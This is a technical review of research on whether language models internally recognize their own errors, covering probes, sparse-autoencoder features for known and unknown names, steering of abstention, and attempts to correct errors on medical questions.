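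Probes also transfer poorly between tasks. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on each of ten datasets, ranging from trivia to mathematics and film reviews, and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance. But little of the transfer remained after the researchers subtracted the performance achievable from the model's output scores alone, except between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several separate signals of correctness rather than a universal one.

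Changing the prompt while keeping the task seems to matter less. Simhi and colleagues trained probes on errors that followed a series of wrong answers in the prompt, then tested the probes on errors that followed a story about two students taking a hard exam. At the layer they examined, accuracy was on average 5 percent lower than for probes trained on the exam prompt. An engineer testing a code error detector should therefore leave whole kinds of bug out of training, not just some programs or prompt wordings.

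### Evidence that does not depend on blocking attention

Orgad and colleagues sorted errors by behavior instead. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and recorded whether the model repeated one wrong answer or gave many different ones. They then trained probes to distinguish each pattern from all the others. Across four models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Although this task differs from separating errors from correct answers, the result also suggests that errors are harder to detect from the model's activations when the model makes them consistently.

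A controlled experiment comes closer to showing the cause. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of fictional people and varied how often a person's surname determined facts such as their birthplace or employer. When surnames and facts were unrelated, some detection methods worked well. When the surname determined the fact 90 percent of the time, most methods, including probes, failed. Refusal training also became less effective, and increasing model size from 100 million to a billion parameters did not help.

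Wang and colleagues then tested existing models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured association by how often the names in the question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as the names in the model's answer. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, detection got worse as this overlap increased, and in the highest-overlap group most methods were barely better than chance. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers could test only through their answers, became more confident and more consistent as overlap increased. That alone is weak evidence of a fault, since names that often appear together are also easier to learn correctly. The results for the two open models are more informative and suggest that the problem extends beyond models of seven or eight billion parameters.

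### Does an AUROC of 0.69 show that models don't know?

The first version of the main paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), concluded that models do not encode truthfulness in their internal states and that associated errors leave "no internal cues". Its measurements contradict this. The 95 percent confidence interval for the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.66 to 0.72 in Llama and 0.61 to 0.65 in Mistral, well above chance. The revised version reports the same AUROC but describes the cues as limited and phrases the title as a question, which fits the evidence better.

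The original title also describes the wrong kind of error. Unassociated errors occur where the model has learned little about the person, and the AUROC for these errors is 0.93. These models are fairly good at recognizing when they lack information, but much worse at recognizing when something they have learned is the wrong answer to the question.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Other experiments show that activations can contain the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where Mistral-7B-Instruct usually gave the same wrong answer but had produced the right one at least once.

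Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this observation into a definition. They collect right and wrong answers to a question, score each one, and calculate:

knowledge = correctly ranked pairs ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

The scores can come from the model's output, such as the probability of each answer, or from a probe on its activations. If the probe ranks answers better than every output-based method, the model has hidden knowledge.

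One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The two right and four wrong answers form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scored higher in three pairs using the model's probabilities, in five when the model was asked whether each answer was true, and in all eight using the probe.

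Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's knowledge score averaged 40 percent higher than the best output-based score. The gap was 14 percent in Llama and 57 percent in Gemma. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The practical gain was much smaller, as choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the sampled answers had always included the right one.

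These findings are compatible with the weak detection of associated errors, even though both experiments include questions about spouses. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, while Cheang and colleagues compare answers to different questions. Suppose a probe scores the right and wrong answers to one question at 0.3 and 0.1, and those to another question at 0.9 and 0.6. It ranks both pairs correctly. But if the model answers the first question correctly and the second wrongly, the correct answer scores 0.3 and the error 0.6, so no cutoff can accept the correct answer and reject the error.

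A gate applies one cutoff to every question, so its recall depends on how scores compare across questions. Hidden knowledge is more useful to a method that chooses among several candidate answers, or to one that reads the right answer from the activations and steers toward it, as Ravulapalli and colleagues did.

### Ignorance and errors made despite knowledge

A model may recognize an error without knowing the right answer. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should sort errors by how well the model knows the answer before steering it, because a steering vector adds no knowledge. They sampled five answers to each question and classed the fact as unknown if none was right. If one to three were right, they classed the model as having no clear preference, and if four or five were right,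 as knowing the fact.

Later work by Simhi and colleagues used six answers and kept only facts the model got right every time or never. When they changed the prompt, the models got 4 to 24 percent of the questions on known facts wrong. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected between 9 and 51 percent of these errors, but no more than 3.2 percent of errors on unknown facts. The design probably widens this gap, because the changed prompt had caused the errors on known facts and the added instruction also told the model to disregard any problems in the text.

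Probes could partly distinguish the two causes of error. They sorted cases into correct answers, errors on known facts and errors on unknown facts with about 50 to 70 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the comparison with steering. Steering reduced errors on known facts by up to 22 percent and errors on unknown facts by less than 8 percent. They take this to confirm their knowledge labels, assuming that steering can help only if the model has the answer. Sadeghi and Becker's random vectors also corrected a few errors, so correcting a single error is weaker evidence of knowledge than the difference between the groups. Simhi and colleagues also found that models made some errors with high certainty despite knowing the answer, and existing methods did disproportionately badly on these.

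Sorting errors by whether the model has learned the right answer produces different groups than sorting them by association. A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace may or may not have also learned that he was born in Honolulu. An engineer needs to know both whether the detector flags an error and whether the model has learned the right answer. If it hasn't, a gated edit can at best turn the error into an abstention.

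Current models often have the right answer stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* without access to activations, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a direct question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's answers in either format were right. To count as known, a fact had to pass the same test on four questions without the passage. Two of these questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

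GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to retrieve about a quarter to a third when they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, they failed to retrieve 11 or 12 percent. Some of the gap between stored and known facts comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four.

Obscurity is also weaker evidence that these models never learned a fact. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited pages, but without reasoning it could retrieve only 63.3 percent of those. So the largest models may not share Llama-3-8B's pattern, in which errors about obscure people mostly involve no learned association. The experiment is encouraging for repair, but it doesn't measure whether the models' activations distinguish their wrong answers from their right ones.

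### What a probe leaves open

A failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, because the probe may be applied to the wrong token or layer. Orgad and colleagues found that signals of correctness are strongest at the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut's capital. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, moving the probe from the last generated token to the answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. Middle and later layers often worked best. Cheang and colleagues took their last-token signal only from the final layer, so a different choice of layer and token might detect associated errors better.

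Whether a probe can detect errors also depends on its form. Suppose an answer is wrong exactly when two numbers in the activation have different signs. The activation contains enough information to identify wrong answers, but no single direction and cutoff can separate them from right ones, so a linear probe would fail even though a small neural network could succeed.

A probe may succeed by detecting something other than the property. For Llama, Cheang and colleagues separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87 using only the person's Wikipedia page views. Much of the probe's AUROC of 0.93 could therefore reflect how familiar the name is. Testing the probe on people of similar popularity would show how well it performs without that cue.

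Even a probe that detects the right property still needs a follow-up intervention to test whether the model uses the signal, as Sharkey and colleagues recommend. Researchers have run such tests on features that respond to known and unknown names.

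## Testing whether a detector controls abstention

To test whether a feature that responds to unfamiliar names affects abstention, researchers change the feature's value and count how often the model abstains. The count depends heavily on how much they change the value and at which tokens. A feature that controls abstention when its value is changed by a large amount may have little effect on it otherwise.

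### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in Gemma 2. They took basketball players, movies, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between. They then recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name, and scored every feature:

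separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

To find a feature for known names, they reversed the subtraction. They computed the score separately for players, movies, cities and songs and ranked each feature by its lowest score, so a feature that responded only to obscure athletes could not rank first. The top-ranked feature for unknown names responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", a film that does not exist, while the one for known names responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

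The researchers found these features in the base model, which had learned only to continue text. They then steered the chat version, which had also been trained on examples that encourage abstention. They added a feature's direction, scaled to about twice the length of the activation, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. With the unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B abstained on almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and declined a question about a well-known basketball player. With the known-name feature, it abstained slightly less often than without steering, and it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

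Steering also suggested how recognition might affect the answer. Increasing the unknown-name feature made later attention heads, including those that fetch facts about a name, attend less to the name. Increasing the known-name feature made them attend more to it.

In a further experiment, the researchers stopped the model from writing along the unknown-name direction at all. They edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, row by row:

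edited row = row − (row · direction) × direction

Abstention fell sharply after this edit. This is better evidence than steering that the model uses the feature, because the edit removes part of the model's ordinary activity instead of adding an unusually strong signal. But the edit acts at every layer and every token, and it removes all activity along the feature's direction, not just the feature's response to names.

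### Inside and outside the natural range

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) audited both features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Both worked as detectors on 800 held-out names, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the known-name feature and 0.75 for the unknown-name feature. The published steering also worked. On 400 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction at the lower end of the original range of strengths raised abstention from 33 to 79 percent. The model switched from answering to abstaining on 197 questions and from abstaining to answering on 13.

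The original study found abstention near 100 percent, and much of the difference between that result and the audit's comes from scoring. Ferrando and colleagues searched each response for stock phrases of abstention. Che and Li had a language model judge the whole response, and any response that supplied an answer counted as an answer, even if it also contained such a phrase. The audit's abstention rate under steering would have been 92 percent by the stock-phrase method.

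A steering strength of 400 raises the feature's value by 113 rather than 400, because the feature's reading weights and writing direction differ. Their dot product is 0.2825, and 400 × 0.2825 = 113. The edit therefore raises a typical value of 4.8 to 117.8. The highest unedited value on 400 further questions about unknown names was 31.7.

Che and Li used those further questions to compare an edit inside the feature's natural range with one outside it. They set the feature, only at the last token of the name, to either 15.5, which is near the 95th percentile of its ordinary values, or 117.8, which the published steering reaches.

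| Value of the unknown-name feature | Abstentions out of 400 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, typically 4.8 | 148 | |
| 15.5, high but natural | 154 | +1.5 (95 percent interval −1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8, beyond every unedited value | 196 | +12.0 |

Only the extreme value clearly changed the response. The natural value had little or no effect, since the interval includes zero and ends at about 4 points.

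Even the extreme value added 12 points, compared with 46 for the published steering, although the feature reached the same level at the name. The two sets of questions came from the same pool, so they are unlikely to explain much of the difference. The published edit also covered the tokens after the name, up to the point where the model starts to write. Most of its effect therefore seems to come from those later tokens, where the direction may influence the wording of a reply in ways unrelated to recognizing a name.

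An edit as long as the original one also weakens everything else in the activation. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that each layer rescales the activation before using it, so a long enough added vector leaves little else for the next layer to use. Suppose the activation has length 1 and the added vector is perpendicular to it with length 2. The sum has length √(1 + 4) = 2.24, so rescaling reduces the original content to 1/2.24, or 45 percent, of its former weight. A vector of length 0.4 would leave 93 percent. Some of the abstentions under published steering may therefore come from weakening the model's representation of the question as well as from signaling "unknown".

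### Changing the name instead of the feature

A model may recognize a thing under one name but not another. Che and Li used this to change recognition through the prompt, for example by asking "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" and then asking the same about "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs of names, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and also increased the known-name feature's activation.

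They then left the rare name in the prompt and copied in internal values from the common-name prompt. Copying the whole activation at the name's last token raised accuracy by 10.6 points, recovering nearly all the gain. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6). The activation at that token therefore contains information that helps the model answer, but the feature does not carry it.

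This experiment measures accuracy, which is a harsh test of a feature that is supposed to control whether the model answers or abstains. A single number for familiarity cannot supply a game's genre, so the known-name feature could fail here and still influence abstention. The result does count against the idea that turning up the feature would give the model access to facts it has stored under another name.

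A null result can also mean that the method is too weak to detect an effect. As a positive control, Che and Li built a refusal direction in the same model from pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. On 100 held-out prompts, they set the score along this direction to its average on refusing prompts, and refusals rose by 29 points (interval 18 to 39). An edit at one layer and one token can therefore change a response while keeping the score within its natural range. The comparison somewhat favors the refusal direction, because that edit acts on the last token of the prompt, right before the reply, while the edit to the unknown-name feature acts on the name.

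### Installation, removal and rescue

The questions in the natural-range test were all about unknown names, so the model may already have had most of the signal it needed. Che and Li avoided this problem by matching each unknown name with a known one in the same type of question and exchanging the feature's values between them. All the results are shares of a natural gap:

natural gap = abstention on unknown names − abstention on known names

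Installation gives each known name the feature value of its unknown partner. If the value is enough to cause abstention, the model should now abstain on known names about as often as on unknown ones:

installation = (abstention on known names with the unknown names' values − abstention on known names) ÷ natural gap

Removal gives each unknown name the value of its known partner, and tests whether abstention depends on the feature:

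removal = (abstention on unknown names − abstention on unknown names with the known names' values) ÷ natural gap

Downstream rescue tests for dependence in another way. The experimenter edits an earlier layer so that the model abstains less on unknown names, keeps that edit in place, and resets the feature to its original value at a later layer. If abstention returns, the earlier edit had worked through the feature:

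rescue = abstention regained by resetting the feature ÷ abstention lost to the earlier edit

Besides the two published features, Che and Li tested a mean-difference direction between known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B and another in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama abstained on 120 of 400 known names and 299 unknown ones, a gap of 179. Giving the known names the unknown names' scores raised abstention from 120 to 280, so installation was 160/179, or 0.89. Giving the unknown names the known names' scores lowered abstention only from 299 to 287, so removal was 12/179, or 0.07. The earlier edit cut abstention on unknown names from 299 to 249, and resetting the direction brought it back to 262, so rescue was 13/50, or 0.26.

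| | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Mean-difference direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Mean-difference direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Verb-agreement features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

In Llama, the direction's natural value is nearly enough to cause abstention, but abstention on unknown names barely depends on the direction. In Gemma, removing the direction closes more than half the gap in abstention, while installing it produces only about a quarter of that gap. An engineer could use the Llama direction at natural values to increase abstention, but the Gemma direction would work better for reducing it.

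A low score for removal or rescue doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. Removing one part of the model changes little if other parts carry the same information, and restoring one part changes little if several have to act together. Che and Li therefore take the larger of the two scores as their measure of use.

For the published features, the scores are low but imprecise. With 148 pairs, the interval for installing the unknown-name feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, and all four intervals include zero. The audit found no clear evidence that either feature accounts for the difference in abstention, but one could still account for a third of it. A more informative result is that unknown names naturally scored only 4.6 units higher than known ones on the unknown-name feature across these pairs, whereas the published steering raises that feature by 113 units, about 25 times as much.

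The last row of the table shows that a set of features can do well on all three tests. The set contains 147 features in Pythia-70M, a very small model, that help it choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Comparing this set with a single feature is not quite fair, because the set covers six layers and can perform far more of the computation. Grammatical number is also simpler than knowing when to abstain.

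These scores also depend on how the experimenter writes the values into the model. When Che and Li used a different method that matched the requested feature values almost exactly, installation for the agreement features fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Many different activations give the same feature values, and the later layers take the activation as input, not the feature values.

Where the edit is made matters at least as much. Setting the refusal direction to its average on prompts the model answers, at one layer and one token, lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing the direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45. So the large effect Ferrando and colleagues found by editing all the weights is compatible with the weak effect of removal at the name alone. The model may use something along the unknown-name direction at other tokens or layers, even though the feature's value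 at the name has little influence.

### Perfect detection of invented names

Another way to study the problem is to use separate directions for detection and control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The model still made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things.

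The researchers built their refusal direction from the model's output weights. Each token has its own row of weights, a direction that makes that token more likely. They averaged the rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", which often open a refusal, and subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They built a detection direction in the same way, subtracting the average for confident openings, such as "Paris", from the average for cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". The two directions are about 83 degrees apart, which is a cosine of 0.12. Two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the alignment is slight but probably not due to chance.

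A second detection direction, the mean difference between activations on invented and real questions, also separated the two groups perfectly. Adding it to the activations made the model abstain less and fabricate more, so choosing it for its AUROC would have made the problem worse. An autoencoder feature was active on 88 percent of the invented questions and none of the real ones, but amplifying it had no effect on abstention, even at fifty times its value, and led to two fewer correct answers.

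The hand-picked detection direction reduced fabrication from about 70 to 40 percent without causing the model to decline any real question, so an angle of 83 degrees evidently doesn't prevent a direction from steering the model.

The researchers then tried to improve on it by rotating it 15 degrees toward the refusal direction:

rotated direction = cos 15° × detection direction + sin 15° × perpendicular part of the refusal direction

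The two weights are 0.97 and 0.26, so the result still points mostly along the detection direction. On 30 new questions with obviously invented names, abstention rose from 40 to 73 percent. On 30 harder ones, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", it rose from 13 to 60 percent. The edit caused one wrongful abstention among 55 real questions.

These figures compare the rotated direction with no edit. The held-out test did not include the unrotated direction, so the figures don't show that the rotation helped. In a preliminary test on 20 easier invented questions, the model abstained on 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one.

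The perfect AUROC may also be partly due to how the names are spelled. "Norlandia" and "Karvistan" sound invented, and the length of the name's vector before the first layer was enough to sort 83 percent of cases correctly. But one attention head also distinguished obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly, which odd spelling alone would not explain. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) suggests how much spelling can contribute, using invented Polish names that were plausible and no longer than real ones. A classifier that saw only letter sequences separated them from real names with an AUROC of 0.79, while probes on four models reached 0.86 to 0.93.

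The angle also depends on the choice of tokens. "I" is on the promoted side of both directions and "The" is on the opposed side of both, which makes the angle smaller. "It" is promoted in one direction and opposed in the other, which makes the angle larger. Other lists could give a different angle, although these lists gave cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models tested. The mean-difference direction, which uses no token list, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, so the lists alone don't explain the lack of close alignment.

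### Why the angle does not settle the matter

Galeone and colleagues tested whether measuring the angle between a detector and a control direction could replace the steering experiment, and found that it could not. The angle for output format was near 0 degrees because they used one vector for both detection and control. When they built a format detector from activations instead, it too was nearly perpendicular to the control direction, although format is easy to steer. The angle also doesn't predict what a model does without an edit. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20, about as small as Gemma's, but it abstained on the invented questions every time.

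The Llama result doesn't require their conclusion that detecting and acting are independent faculties. A model that declines invented questions and answers real ones must have some signal that affects its response, but the measured direction may not carry that signal.

In Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka found a familiarity direction that clearly controls abstention, though it is nearly perpendicular to a refusal direction (cosine −0.14, about 98 degrees). He computed it as the mean difference between activations on well-known Polish athletes and on obscure or invented ones. Shifting activations toward "unfamiliar" raised abstention on the well-known athletes from 24 to 100 percent. Shifting them the other way cut abstention on the obscure or invented ones from 73 percent to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead.

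The edits were also much smaller than those of Ferrando and colleagues. Adding a vector about 13 percent as long as the activation eliminated abstention on unfamiliar names, and one about 39 percent as long raised abstention on well-known names to 100 percent. Random vectors of the larger size never caused an abstention in Polish and reduced the text to gibberish. This is strong evidence that the detector controls abstention, and muting the rest of the activation can hardly explain the effect.

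Brzezinka acknowledges that it is less certain whether Gemma-4 uses the direction by itself. He added the vector at every token, including those the model was writing, and tested it on the same names he had used to build it. Even a vector that is short compared with the whole activation can also move the score along one direction beyond its natural range. Swapping natural values between names, as Che and Li did, would help settle whether the model uses the direction by itself.

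Three other models in his study recognized invented names about as well as Gemma-4 but never abstained in 1,600 answers each. Gemma-4 abstained in 52 to 64 percent of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3 percent of those about cities. Abstention thus depends on a learned policy as well as on recognition, and editing the detector cannot change whether a model abstains if the model has no such policy.

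A detector's accuracy is no better than the angle at predicting whether its direction will steer behavior. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports two probes for different behavioral traits that accounted for 79.5 and 79.2 percent of the variation. The direction from the slightly better probe had no steering effect, while the other steered its trait successfully.

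### Amplifying a weak signal

If a model recognizes that it should abstain but answers anyway, making the signal stronger seems the natural remedy. Nguyen and colleagues tried this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with and without an answer. Right before the reply, they computed a margin:

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

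A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched the full reply in 97.6 percent of cases. The margin ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable ones. In those cases, a lower margin often reflected some recognition that the question was unanswerable, but not enough to make the model abstain.

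The researchers identified a set of attention heads and feed-forward layers, typically about 5 percent of the total, that influenced the margin. Those that favored answering were concentrated in earlier layers than those that favored abstention. When the researchers multiplied the output of the abstention-favoring parts by up to three, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. The models became more cautious without getting better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones, much as if a cutoff had been moved. Even when the output was multiplied by 100 or 1,000, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

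Reading the signal worked better than amplifying it. The researchers trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of these parts and let it decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own margin, and wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. The separate contributions evidently contain information that is lost when the model adds them up.

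Such a classifier has to recognize when no answer is available, but it doesn't have to control the model, because a program outside the model can replace the answer with "I don't know". This is often the simpler choice for an engineer who wants only abstention. The experiment covers only questions that have no available answer, so it doesn't show that the same parts would reveal a wrong answer to an answerable question. Such errors would probably be harder to catch.

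### An improvement that turned out to be fabrication

Changing when a model abstains is useful only if it then abstains on the right questions. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino (2026) looked for a feature that could better match abstention to what the model knows in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained to reason before answering. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering it did not improve the match.

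Removing 200 features at once, 0.3 percent of the autoencoder's total, had an effect four to eight standard deviations beyond that of removing 200 random features. This would count as a success by the usual statistical standard, but the edit had made the model fabricate more. Vicentino had another language model check the answers and found that, on known names, wrong answers had risen from 62 to 77 percent and correct ones had fallen from 8 percent to zero.

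The model gave few correct answers before the edit, even on names labeled as known, so this is a poor setting in which to look for improvement. But the low starting accuracy doesn't excuse the edit's result, which was no correct answers on those names. The comparison with random features showed that the 200 features had a specific effect, but not that the effect was beneficial.

### Checks for an experimenter

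The evidence an experimenter needs depends on the purpose. If the goal is only to increase abstention, it is enough to show that an edit controls it, and an edit outside the feature's natural range may work if its net gain is positive. Explaining why the model abstained, or predicting from the feature's ordinary value that it will, requires evidence that the model uses the feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction for refusal. An edit that changes refusal shows its effect under the tested conditions, but it doesn't identify the mechanism or guarantee the same effect on new kinds of prompt.

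A reasonable sequence of tests is as follows:

1. Record the feature's values on ordinary questions at the tokens to be edited. After each edit, read the feature again and report the value it reached, because the steering strength alone says little.
2. Set the feature to values inside and outside that range. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) recommends a grid that tries one feature, several features together and a matched random direction, each at several strengths.
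3. Include a positive control, such as a refusal direction at its natural value, so that a null result is informative.
4. Exchange natural values between matched known and unknown names, and run a rescue test. Repeat the edit at other tokens and layers before concluding that the model does not use the feature.
5. Count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for known and unknown names, using names that played no part in choosing the feature. Include other reasons for abstaining too, since the detector in *Dr. No* transferred unevenly between different kinds of unanswerable question.

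| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The feature separates new known and unknown names | The model recognizes the difference, or something that goes with it, such as spelling | Whether the feature affects the response |
| Abstention changes only outside the natural range | The edit can control abstention | Whether the model uses the feature without an edit |
| Installation is high | The feature's natural value is enough to cause abstention at that place | Whether abstention normally depends on it |
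| Removal is high | Abstention depends on the feature at that place | Whether the feature is enough by itself |
| Rescue is high | The earlier edit worked largely through the feature | Whether other influences on abstention also pass through it |
| Removal and rescue are both low | There is little sign of use at that place | Whether other features or tokens carry the same information |
| Abstention rises on known and unknown names alike | The model has become more cautious | Whether it can be made more selective |

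Even a feature that passes all these tests controls only whether the model answers. Experiments on medical questions show that correcting a wrong answer is harder.

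## When a recognized error is not corrected: medical questions

A model can abstain if it detects that its answer is probably wrong, but to correct the answer it also needs the right one. On a yes-or-no question, knowing that one answer is wrong identifies the other as right. On an exam question with five options, a perfect error signal rules out only one, and choosing at random among the other four would correct only a quarter of the errors.

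A language model may fail to correct an error even when told where it is. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) tested how well GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, finds and corrects errors in medical texts. Its corrections scored 0.67 on the full test set and 0.72 when the prompt identified the sentence containing the error, so most of the shortfall from a perfect score remained when the model no longer had to find the error. The score measures how closely the wording matches a reference correction, so valid corrections that are worded differently lose points.

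Three studies from 2026 tried to correct medical errors by editing activations in models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Missed hazards in patient messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked models to triage 400 patient cases. Physicians judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of these, a recall of 45.1 percent, while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

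The paper calculates its 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does by subtracting the model's recall from the probe's AUROC, which is a different measure. By accuracy, a fairer comparison, the probe classified 96 percent of cases correctly and the model 70 percent. Some of that gap comes from the keyword program that scored the replies, which counted "call your doctor" as detecting a hazard but not advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined program put the model's recall at 72.9 percent, so at least 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed were arguably detected.

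Much of the probe's success may also come from how the cases were written. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing. Physicians had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A detector that only told physicians' writing from real messages would flag 92 percent of the hazardous cases and 27 percent of the benign ones, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe's high AUROC is therefore weaker evidence that the model recognizes medical hazards than it appears.

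Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features set to their average on detected hazards, or twice that | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Vector added at layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
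| Vector added at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 5 | Qwen | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Steerling-8B passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named concepts, whose values an engineer can set directly. Editing the concepts most associated with a hazard corrected 20 percent of missed hazards but undid 53 percent of correct detections, which was no better than editing random concepts. The hazard concepts had almost the same average value on detected hazards (0.053) as on missed ones (0.051), so there was little difference for an edit to correct. The researchers trained their probe only on Qwen, so they had no probe results showing that Steerling recognized the hazards it missed.

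The sparse autoencoder edit changed none of Qwen's classifications. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for it, but they did not measure this. Their autoencoder was trained on only about 63,000 tokens and had 1,455 features active on a typical token, so changing 20 of them may have barely altered the activation. A positive control, like the refusal direction Che and Li used, would have shown whether the edit could change any response.

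The last two methods added the mean difference from missed to detected hazards. At strength 1, one corrected six cases and lost six, and the other corrected five and lost five. The stronger edits had net gains of 11 and 15 cases. A random vector did worse at strength 5, but the researchers did not test one at strength 10.

Even the gain of 15 is uncertain, because the damage count covers only hazards. Qwen had correctly cleared 216 benign cases, and turning 7 percent of them into false alarms would cancel the gain. The researchers also built the vectors from the same cases they used for testing. The keyword program decided which hazards counted as missed, so the vectors may partly change how Qwen words its advice.

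Triage is a yes-or-no judgment, so a probe that reliably detected hazards would already give the correct answer. A program outside the model could send every message the probe flags to a clinician, as Basu and colleagues suggest, without editing the model. Before relying on the probe, a hospital would need to test it on far more than the 12 real messages with hazards in this study.

### Wrong answers after long reasoning

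Liu studied Llama-3.1-8B's errors on medical exam questions that it usually gets right. The model answered each of 10,178 questions ten times. When at least six of the ten answers were correct, Liu labeled the wrong ones "overthinking" if they were longer than 200 tokens, and nearly all were. The label doesn't establish that long reasoning caused the errors.

A probe separated overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing "other". It found only 34 percent of the overthinking errors. The abstract describes the 71.6 percent as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, but the body of the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3 percent. A different probe separated overthinking from correct answers with 81.5 percent accuracy.

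Both probes read the activation at the end of the response. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, balanced accuracy was only 54.4 percent. Most of the signal therefore appears while the model is reasoning, which may be too late for an edit that has to change that reasoning.

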